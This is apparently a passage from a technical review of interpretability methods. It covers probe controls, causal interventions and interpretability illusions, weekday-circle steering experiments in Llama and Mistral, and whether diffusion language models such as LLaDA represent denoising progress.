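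Arithmetic was the main exception. On intermediate results of calculations, the remainder gave better rankings than the whole activation in OLMo, while in Llama the two parts together did better than either alone. This fits the evidence that models represent numbers partly on circles. Overall, most of what the readout could interpret was in the straight part, but the readout is linear and may miss information that later layers extract in other ways.

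Mackey and colleagues call the decomposition a heuristic because it is exact only for simple cases, such as rays from the origin and circles or spheres centred on it. It is not exact for a straight line that misses the origin. On the line of points (a, 2), for example, the tangent direction at (3, 2) is (1, 0), so the projection keeps the 3 and assigns the 2 to the curved part. They measure from zero because the model rescales activations relative to zero. But activations in a layer often share a large offset, and some of the improvement in the rankings could come from removing that offset rather than curved features.

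## What does a successful probe prove?

A high probe score can mean that an activation contains some information, that the information is easy to read, or that the model uses it. An activation can contain information that is hard to read, and the model may not use information even when it is easy to read. In the Mess3 network, for example, the most accurate probe for beliefs pointed almost at right angles to the plane that the network used.

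Showing that activations contain some piece of information proves little by itself. If every input produces a different activation, the activation contains everything in the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can then learn any task from it. By that standard, the activations for a chess position contain the best move even if the model can't play chess.

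A successful linear probe shows that information is easy to read from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues treat this as a claim about how a representation forms, which concerns the step from input to activation. A claim that the model uses the information concerns the step from activation to output. To show this, a researcher has to change the representation and get the change in output expected for that concept.

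In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, before the model's own scores reflected it. The probe could learn any direction, but the model's scores depended on the fixed weights of its two answer tokens, which didn't yet line up with the information. Conversely, the onion networks used a code that a search for linear subspaces would miss.

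### What an R² of 0.5 means

The formula for R² is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the true values).

Denoising progress has a variance of about 0.08 if it is sampled evenly between 0 and 1. A probe with a mean squared error of 0.04 then has an R² of 1 − 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. Its typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, is 0.20, compared with about 0.28 for always guessing the average. An R² of 0.5 therefore cuts the typical error by less than a third.

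The score also depends on the range of values in the test. If the same probe makes errors of the same size on values between 0.25 and 0.75, where the variance is only about 0.02, its R² is about −1. A negative R² means guessing the average would have been more accurate.

Correlation, unlike R², does not penalize predictions that are all off by the same amount. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but R² is −12.5.

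### Four controls

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control to check whether a probe is memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word.

| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Gap |
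|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes' scores on the real labels are almost identical, but the largest probe could do nearly as well on meaningless labels. The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but the gap between its accuracy on real and meaningless labels was larger on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0).

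The random tags are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag never changes, so the control tests only memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on the random tags drops sharply when the activations come from an untrained model, so the control measures the representation as well as the probe.

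When a quantity changes over the course of a text, a probe that memorises words is less of a worry than one that detects position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this in probes that separate successful from failed cases. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts, so they were detecting more than position.

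Another control is to run the same analysis on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. For the paper, researchers trained linear probes for sentiment on the language model BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. Twenty random copies can be enough for this control, because if the real model beats them all, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

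A related control measures how much a probe can recover from the raw input. The same researchers repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test for latitude and longitude on the small model Pythia-160m. Probes on the starting vectors of the place names, before any layer had run, reached an R² of about 0.45. Passing those vectors through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so the model does add something, but comparing its score with zero would greatly overstate how much.

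Finally, a probe should work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. They probed for depth, the number of brackets currently open, and for distance, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. On longer or more deeply nested strings, the probes' predictions still correlated with the true values, but R² became negative. The models still matched at least 99.4% of widely separated brackets correctly, so whatever they relied on carried over to the new strings better than the probes did.

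### The dispute over nonlinear probes

The argument for nonlinear probes is that a model may store useful information in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. The model could still use this information, because its feed-forward layers can compute nonlinear functions.

A nonlinear probe may compute the answer itself. The nonlinear probe for black and white discs in Othello may have done this by combining whose turn it was with whether a disc belonged to that player, even if the model never combined them.

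Linear probes are less open to this objection, but they don't escape it. If an activation stores the lengths of the last ten tokens along ten directions, a linear probe can add them up and output a character count that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that a probe with a small hidden layer is a good compromise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled the gap between accuracy on the real tags and on the random tags. It therefore makes sense to report scores for probes of several sizes, each with its own control.

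If a curve's shape is known, a linear probe is often a better test for it than a more flexible probe. Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine of a weekday's angle, which tests for a circle without making the probe flexible enough to create one.

### Removing, swapping and adding

One way to test whether a model uses a direction is to delete it. If u has length 1, the edited activation is

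h − (h·u)u.

With h = (3, 1, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the readout is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6u from h leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose readout along u is zero. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe could read and checked whether the model's behaviour changed, an approach they called amnesic probing.

Sharma and colleagues did this with their bracket models. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's depth predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true values, yet removing the depth directions didn't reduce accuracy at all. Removing a few distance directions also had almost no effect, although removing a random subspace of the same size did substantial damage. Accuracy depended instead on which positions the second layer attended to. When the researchers blocked its attention to the matching open bracket, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about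 1 point when they blocked a random connection.

The model probably does use these variables, even though the deletion result suggests that they are readable but unused. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that attention compares, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the model attends.

Backup copies of information can hide its use in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Deleting either copy alone doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the two together.

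Swapping activations between inputs gives a more specific test. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might be following. For choosing between "is" and "are", it could be "find out whether the subject is singular or plural, then pick the verb". The researcher runs the model on "The keys near the cabinet" and "The key near the cabinet", and moves the readout along u from one run to the other:

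h_new = h_target + (u·h_source − u·h_target)u.

If u carries the subject's number, changing u should change the verb. Causal abstraction is the general framework for such tests. In this framework, an algorithm describes the model if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as changing the matching parts of the model.

Researchers often don't know u in advance. Distributed alignment search, a popular method described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), learns the subspace by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. It looks for the subspace whose swaps most often produce the algorithm's answer. Its score is the share of swaps on new inputs that produce that answer.

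A simpler test is to add a vector for the concept and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output. A random direction is nearly orthogonal to the concept's direction, so it should produce only a small fraction of the concept's effect. If its effect is nearly as large, the concept vector has probably just disrupted the model. A fairer but stricter comparison uses the difference between two randomly chosen activations, since later layers may not respond to directions along which activations rarely vary.

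### Can an intervention create the mechanism it finds?

Edits can produce activations that no input would. On the weekday circle, which has radius 1, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Taking the horizontal coordinate from Tuesday and the vertical one from Wednesday gives (0.62, 0.97), which is off the circle, at a distance of 1.15 from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates causes this problem for nearly every shape. They also measured shifts away from natural activations with three common methods, including distributed alignment search and SAE reconstruction.

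A shift does no harm if the later layers ignore it. In other cases, it can trigger computations that never happen on real inputs, and the output may still look right. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number.

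An input of 1 has activation (1, 0, 1). Swapping in the readout for an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for an input of 5, even though the model doesn't use this direction to compute its output on real inputs. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every real input. The edit worked because it used variation in the first number to make the second nonzero. Replacing both numbers with their values for an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

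Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on a task where the model has to name the person who received something. Swapping one learned direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the score gap between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. They don't reject such methods altogether, because they also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream and supported it with evidence about how other parts of the model write and read it.

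Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. The test splits a direction into a part that the next step uses and a part that it does not, then checks whether the first part alone has the same effect as the whole direction. In the toy network, the third number does carry the input. Swapping it changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping only the part of that direction that the next step uses changes the output to 1.8, so the test classifies the correct explanation as an illusion.

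Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The learned directions in the feed-forward layers changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of swaps, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original questions right. They think the search failed to find anything.

A partial swap that has a larger effect than a swap of the whole activation is still a useful warning sign, but it isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the full swap.

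Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the dispute testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off and see which interventions had depended on them. When they ran distributed alignment search on models with easily detectable pathways, 81–100% of its successes on a pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways. Measuring how far edited activations were from natural ones didn't help identify these cases, because on that task they tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful edits.

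A better test was to force later neurons back into their natural ranges and measure how much of the effect survived. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unnatural activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, where the search wasn't allowed to use the genuine subspace. The true figures could be higher, because the test can miss cases where every neuron stays within its natural range but the combination is unnatural. Still, dormant pathways seem to be a danger mainly when optimisation is used to search for an effect, and less so when the intervention is chosen in advance.

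The danger grows if the search can use nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, swaps can make any network appear to follow any algorithm for a task that the network solves. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation for each possible output. Roughly, the map itself can then identify the input from its activation, look up the algorithm's answer, and substitute an activation that produces that answer.

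In their experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on swaps in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to this only in the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues allow that testing generalisation may still be a safeguard. But the old objection to nonlinear probes also applies to causal tests. A swap is informative only if the researcher assumes some limit on how the model stores the variable.

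### A checklist for hidden variables

To judge whether a hidden variable is easy to read from a model, ask:

- Does the claim name the model, layer, quantity and dataset, along with the object, procedure, property and allowed changes of coordinates that Yao and colleagues ask for?
- Does the probe beat the same probe on shuffled labels, on untrained copies of the model and on the raw input?
- Does it work on new inputs where the quantity no longer goes along with position, length or topic?
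- How many layers, probes and quantities did the researchers try before they found this one?

To judge whether the model uses it, ask:

- Does changing the variable change the output in the predicted way, and by much more than a random change of the same size?
- Does the effect survive when later neurons have to stay within their natural ranges?
- Did the researchers choose the direction before measuring its effect on the output, or did they search for whichever direction had the effect they wanted?

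## Do points between known values mean anything?

Researchers who draw a circle of weekdays have seven mean activations, one for each day, and no data between them. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight, uncertainty about which of the two days it is, or nothing. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that every point on such a curve represents some value of the concept.

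Two kinds of evidence would support the assumption: some natural inputs produce activations on the arcs, and moving an activation onto an arc changes the model's output as an in-between value would.

### The case for a continuous ring

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), provides the best-known steering evidence. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a spline (a smooth curve) through the seven means. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve in turn.

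Along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. This makes sense if the days lie on an ideal circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is then only 0.22 from the centre, so it isn't close to any day.

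Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities. Steering along the activation curve kept the outputs closer to this output curve than steering in a straight line did (a total deviation of 0.34 against 0.93). Bhalla and colleagues saw similarly smooth changes at layer 19 when they moved between the means for Wednesday and Thursday, and saw them for colours and temperatures too.

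These results show that the curve is a better route than a straight line between distant days, but they are weaker evidence that the points between neighboring days mean anything. The curve passes through the means for Tuesday and Wednesday, so moving along it should produce those days in order whatever lies between them. The output curve is also a spline through seven averages, so staying close to it between two days doesn't show that the model ever produces such outputs by itself.

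Engels and colleagues noted that weekday activations normally cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. They then gave Mistral 7B ordinary phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer-30 activations in the plane of the weekdays. The early versions moved towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next one, as they would if the circle represented continuous time. The plot didn't show whether the model uses these shifts.

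### Steering near the start of the model

Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering experiment at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation at the weekday and measured the effect at the full stop. They avoided questions about weekdays for their main test because having to name a day might by itself make a model behave as if there were seven separate states. Day names receive 74% of the next-token probability after Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, but only 2% after these sentences.

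With equal steps around the ring, both the output and the layer-28 activation changed little near each day and quickly between days. When the researchers steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

They also measured sensitivity, meaning how far the layer-28 activation moves in response to a tiny change at layer 2. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between days than at the days themselves.

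| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions combined | Share of movement in the middle half of an arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 | 74% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 | 55% |

The last column is a rough conversion of the first, assuming that sensitivity rises and falls like a sine wave between days. A perfectly steady response would give 50%, and a sudden jump halfway would give 100%. By this measure, the steps are clear but gradual in Llama and Mistral and barely present in GPT-2 XL.

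Part of the effect comes from the day names in the vocabulary, whose scores change a lot as the activation moves around the ring. When Gupta and colleagues removed these tokens from the output, the pattern weakened, but its seven peaks remained.

The two papers' results don't conflict, because steering affects different things depending on the position and layer. On Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions, steering the day in the question at layer 2 produced steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. Steering at the answer position didn't work before layer 18, and by layer 22, changing the activation at the day in the question no longer changed the answer. The smooth curve at layer 28 therefore mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give.

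### Why late steering looks smooth

Smooth changes are easy to get near the end of a model. Leaving aside the final rescaling, each token's score is a weighted sum of the last activation's components, so the log-odds between two tokens change at a constant rate along a straight path. If they go from 4 to −4 in four equal steps, the first token's share of the two tokens' probability goes from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. This would happen with "Paris" and "seven" as well as with "Monday" and "Tuesday", so a smooth change alone is not evidence of a concept halfway between the two tokens.

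When the intervention is earlier in the model, the remaining layers can turn a steady change into a jump. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activation from its value on one text to its value on another that differed only in the last token. For some pairs of texts, the output stayed close to the first text's output for a while, then quickly switched to the second's. The switch was sharper with more layers between the intervention and the measurement. It disappeared when they held the feed-forward outputs fixed, but fixing the attention outputs made little difference. So steering at layer 28 could look smooth even if the weekdays were seven separate states, because few layers remain to sharpen the change.

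The steps at layer 2 are ambiguous too. Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces that kind of activation. They base this partly on *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which found flat regions around natural activations, with sharp boundaries between them. The boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models, except in the Gemma models.

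How steadily a model's output changes between two known values doesn't show whether the points in between mean anything. In one of Janiak and colleagues' examples, moving from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" changed the output almost steadily, even though there is no word halfway between "mist" and "dust". Conversely, a model predicting line breaks has to change its prediction abruptly when the next word stops fitting, even though every number of remaining characters occurs in real text.

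Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. They also say the high sensitivity between days could come from how they drew the curve. If the model has in-between states, a spline through seven means could miss them.

### What could lie between Monday and Tuesday?

Looking for inputs that put activations on the arcs between days is more informative, and time of day is the obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]," combining 22 clock hours with each weekday. If noon sat at the day's own position on the ring, 11 p.m. should be 11/24 of the way to the next day, about 24 degrees further round. The largest shift they found was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

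The shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The model does represent the hour, but mostly outside the weekday plane, which contained only 0.2% of the variation among the mean activations for different hours.

To see whether the model uses the small shift, the researchers took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's average predicted hour. Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed this prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then moved the activation by the same amount along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, after removing the part of that difference that ran along the ring. Moving towards "early" changed the prediction by −1.8 hours, and moving towards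 "late" changed it by +1.1 hours. Moving in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. This is the paper's strongest result because it shows that the predicted hour can be steered, but not by moving around the ring.

The arcs could instead represent uncertainty about the day. In small networks trained on hidden Markov processes, points between the corners of a triangle represent uncertain beliefs. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days, and read the layer-28 activation at the full stop.

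As the preference became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. With an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence left no doubt about the day, and they still lined up with one of the two days. When the sentence favoured the other of the two days, 76–95% of the activations lined up with it.

Averaging the activations would have hidden the two clusters. On the ideal circle, the average of equal numbers of Monday and Wednesday points lies in Tuesday's direction, at 0.62 of the radius, even if no single activation is near Tuesday. The researchers avoided this problem by examining the clusters separately. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close together to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for the arcs between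 those days, which are the ones in question.

The last test used natural text, in case the arcs represent something the researchers hadn't thought of. They took 32,799 web excerpts that ended in a weekday and read the layer-28 activation at that word. At first, the arcs looked well filled, because activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their mean and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

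Most of this scatter arose because context shifted all seven days together. Suppose the words before "Monday" add (−0.19, 0.39) to its position on the ideal circle, moving it from (1, 0) to (0.81, 0.39), halfway along the straight line to Tuesday. The same words would move "Tuesday" from (0.62, 0.78) to (0.43, 1.17), so the two days would be as far apart as before. The researchers therefore ended every excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, which left seven separate clusters.

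This is good evidence that the arcs are mostly empty when a text names a weekday, but the tests didn't cover every place where an in-between value might appear. The excerpts stopped at the weekday, before a word like "morning" or "night" could follow. The uncertainty and natural-text tests also covered only layer 28, so they provide little evidence about the early layers, where the steering steps appeared.

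### Testing a variable that really is continuous

Weekdays are an unfavourable case for continuity because they have only seven values. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays and leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for future work. Their results don't show that the curves for dates or character counts are made up of separate states.

A sensible output at an in-between point isn't enough to show that a curve represents a continuous variable, because models can give sensible outputs for inputs that never occur. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits a sentence mentioned when it contained "apple" four times. They gradually reduced the weight that attention gave to these tokens, as if each were a fraction of a token. The model's answer changed from 4 to 3, 2 and 1. Real text contains no fractional tokens,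 so the model can't have learned this orderly response from seeing them.

Real in-between inputs are therefore essential. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) used series of 11 images that changed gradually, for example from yellow to red, in a model that processes both images and text. The activations moved steadily from one concept to the other. A continuous variable would produce this result, but an untrained network might too, because the colours in the images also changed steadily. With text, researchers could use quantities such as 2.5 hours or 40% full, and subtract any shift that affects all values equally.

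A curve should also predict values that researchers left out when they fitted it. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, came close to testing this. They steered models to random points on a weekday curve and had another model score the resulting text out of 2. Leaving out some of the days when fitting the curve lowered the score only slightly, from 1.93 to 1.84 in Gemma 3 27B and from 1.71 to 1.69 in Llama 3.1 8B. But text scores well if it is fluent and mentions a variety of weekdays, even if they are the wrong days for those points on the curve. A stricter test would fit the curve without Wednesday, then check whether steering the model to the point where the curve predicts Wednesday makes it write "Wednesday".

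Steering to a point between two known values should produce an in-between value, not a mixture of the two. A model that answers "2" half the time and "3" half the time averages 2.5 without ever representing it, so researchers have to look at the whole distribution of answers. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this difference in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. When they steered along the curve for the car's position, the frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight path, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place. In this case, the car can actually occupy the in-between positions, and the network had seen many of them.

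The intervention should also work at layers well before the last one. Steering along Modell's curve for release dates, which has no long empty stretches to cross, partly meets this condition. It worked best at layers 8 and 14 of 32 and had no effect by layer 20.

If sensitivity still rises and falls along such a curve, researchers can refit the curve using different values. For example, they could fit it first to the means for 10, 20 and 30, then to the means for 15, 25 and 35. If the low points in sensitivity move to 15, 25 and 35, they come from how the researchers fitted the curve. If they stay at 10, 20 and 30, the model itself responds differently at those values.

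## Why look for denoising progress inside a diffusion language model?

Denoising progress lacks the gaps that make the weekday circle hard to interpret. A diffusion language model that fills in a 256-token response one token at a time passes through 257 levels of completion in ordinary use. Researchers can also calculate the true value at every step, though it is less obvious that this value is useful to the model.

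### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, a transformer with 8 billion parameters. Unlike a left-to-right model, it lets attention bring in information from later tokens as well as earlier ones. For each training text, the training program picks a masking level s at random between 0 and 1. It then goes through the text and, with probability s, replaces each token with a special mask token. The model has to predict the original token at every masked position, and its loss is

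(1/s) × the sum of −log p(original token) over the masked positions.

The factor 1/s makes up for the varying number of masks. In an eight-token text with s = 0.75, about six tokens are masked, and dividing the sum of their penalties by 0.75 gives eight times the average penalty. With s = 0.25, about two are masked, and dividing by 0.25 also gives eight times the average. Without this factor, heavily masked texts would dominate training.

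LLaDA was trained this way on 2.3 trillion tokens, then on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. The second stage masked only response tokens and padded short responses with end-of-sequence tokens. The model had to predict this padding like any other response token, which taught it to write short answers in a long window.

To generate text, a program adds a chosen number of masks to the end of the prompt. At each step, the model predicts all the masked tokens at once, and the program keeps some predictions and remasks the rest. When it goes from level t to a lower level s, it remasks a share s/t of the new predictions. With eight tokens and four steps, the levels are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The first step remasks 75% of eight predictions, which leaves two visible tokens. The second remasks two thirds of six predictions, which brings the total to four visible tokens. Kept tokens don't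 change again. The program uses the levels to set how many predictions it keeps, but it doesn't pass them to the model.

In theory, the program should choose at random which predictions to keep, but it often keeps the ones the model is most confident about. For the fine-tuned LLaDA, this reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 72.0% to 12.9%, because the responses contained far too many end-of-sequence tokens. Filling in the response in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right raised accuracy to 73.8%. It also leaves the visible part of a response mostly on the left, while in training the visible tokens are scattered at random.

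*Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes Dream, a diffusion language model initialized with the weights of a left-to-right model, Qwen2.5-7B. Like Qwen2.5-7B, it uses the activation at one position to predict the token at the next. Its training replaces 1/s with a separate weight for each masked token, which is larger when visible tokens are nearby.

### What τ measures

For a response window of L tokens, Rulli and colleagues define denoising progress as

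τ = 1 − (number of masked response tokens) / L.

If six of eight response tokens are masked, τ = 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The prompt doesn't count.

On average, a masking level of s produces a τ of 1 − s, but chance can make τ differ from 1 − s in a given text. With s = 0.75, the program might mask five or seven of eight tokens instead of the expected six. The difference is tiny in long texts. A result in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implies that counting the masks in a 1,024-token text gives s with a typical error of at most 0.016.

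Diffusion models for images usually receive the noise level, or an equivalent "timestep", as an extra input. LLaDA and Dream don't, but their input includes the masks, so τ is hidden only in the sense that the models don't receive it as a separate number. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku was hidden in the same sense.

τ isn't quite progress in the everyday sense either. A 100-token answer in a 512-token window leaves room for 412 end-of-sequence tokens. If the model filled those in first, τ would reach 0.80 before it had written a word of the answer.

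Several other quantities are easy to confuse with τ. If a 24-token prompt comes before the eight response tokens and τ is 0.25, the number of masks is 6 and the masked share of the whole input is 6/32, or about 19%. The first stage of training has no prompts, so it doesn't push the model to treat the response separately. A researcher who tests only one prompt length and one response length can't use a probe to distinguish these quantities.

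### The argument for looking

The case for a search rests on three premises:

- The model can compute τ from its input.
- τ indicates how uncertain the missing tokens are, so it could help the model predict them.
- Models represent other quantities that they have to infer, and do so in a form that researchers can read.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because an attention head outputs a weighted average of information from other tokens. Suppose six of the eight response tokens are masked. If a head gives all eight equal weight and reads a 1 from each mask and a 0 from every other token, its output is 6/8 = 0.75, which is 1 − τ. But a network with random weights also averages information across tokens, so its activations might carry τ without any training.

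The second premise is true on average, since seeing more of a text can't, on average, make the rest harder to predict. In *CAI-DLLM*, Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos (2026) generated 256-token responses with LLaDA in four blocks. They found that later blocks needed fewer steps, and they attribute this to the extra text already in place.

But all the tokens in a response share the same τ at each step, even though some are far harder to predict than others. Amin and colleagues measured this on 1,319 maths problems, counting a prediction as stable once it had stayed the same for three steps. Tokens that the model predicted with over 50% confidence at the first step became stable after about 5 steps, while those predicted with under 25% confidence took about 30 to 50 steps. Ye and colleagues designed Dream's weights around a similar observation, that a single masking level for the whole text doesn't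 reflect how much context each token has. After "The capital of France is", a model can predict "Paris" with near certainty even when τ is 0. At best, τ is a rough guide for tokens that the visible words reveal little about.

The third premise is an argument by analogy. Its closest precedents are character counts and belief states, because the model had to infer both. Rulli and colleagues also cite five works as general background on the geometry of activations. Simple tools can read the topics studied by Saglam and colleagues and the belief states studied by Shai and colleagues. Tiblias and colleagues' method could test whether τ fits a line or a curve. Joshi and colleagues' estimates of dimension are less relevant because they don't identify a particular variable. Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that a search with an SAE could easily miss τ.

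None of these works studied a diffusion language model or predicts that one will represent τ. Shai and colleagues come closest, but in their setting theory specifies exactly which belief an ideal predictor needs. Applying the same reasoning to masked text, we would expect a model to represent whatever in the input helps it predict the missing tokens, with no special role for the share of tokens that are visible.

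### Why a model might need no clock

*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reason to doubt the search. It proves that the ideal prediction for a masked token depends only on the visible tokens, not on the masking level.

This is because the masks fall without regard to what the words are. Take the text "the cat sat on the" followed by one mask, and count each word as a token. The probability that the original ended in "mat" and that the program then produced this pattern of masks is

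P("the cat sat on the mat") × (1 − s)⁵ × s.

For "sofa", the first factor changes but (1 − s)⁵ × s stays the same, so it cancels when you compare the two words. The ratio of the probability of "mat" to that of "sofa" is the same at s = 0.1 and s = 0.9. With more masks, the exponents change, but the factor containing s is still the same for every candidate.

Zheng and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the training objective. They prove that the best possible network's output does not depend on the time, even if the network receives it as an input. They also rewrite the loss without any masking level. For a text of L tokens, the loss is the average penalty per masked token when n randomly chosen tokens are masked, summed over n from 1 to L. This sum equals the expected total penalty for guessing the text one token at a time in random order.

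Experiments support the theory. Ou and colleagues took SEDD, an earlier diffusion language model that takes the time as an input, and removed that input and the parts of the network that process it. They trained the new version with the same loss for the same number of steps. The table shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Test text | Small, with time | Small, without | Medium, with time | Medium, without |
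|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 50.92 | 49.57 | 42.77 | 42.30 |
| WikiText2 | 41.84 | 38.83 | 31.04 | 29.17 |
| Penn Treebank | 114.24 | 111.74 | 87.12 | 75.16 |
| WikiText103 | 40.62 | 37.46 | 29.98 | 28.03 |
| One Billion Words | 79.29 | 72.35 | 61.19 | 57.45 |

The version without the time did better in every comparison. Ou and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Sahoo and colleagues kept the parts of the network that process the time but always gave them a zero, which had little effect on perplexity. Zheng and colleagues tried something similar during generation. When a step left the text unchanged, they reused the network's previous output even though the time had changed. This did no harm, even with a network that normally receives the time.

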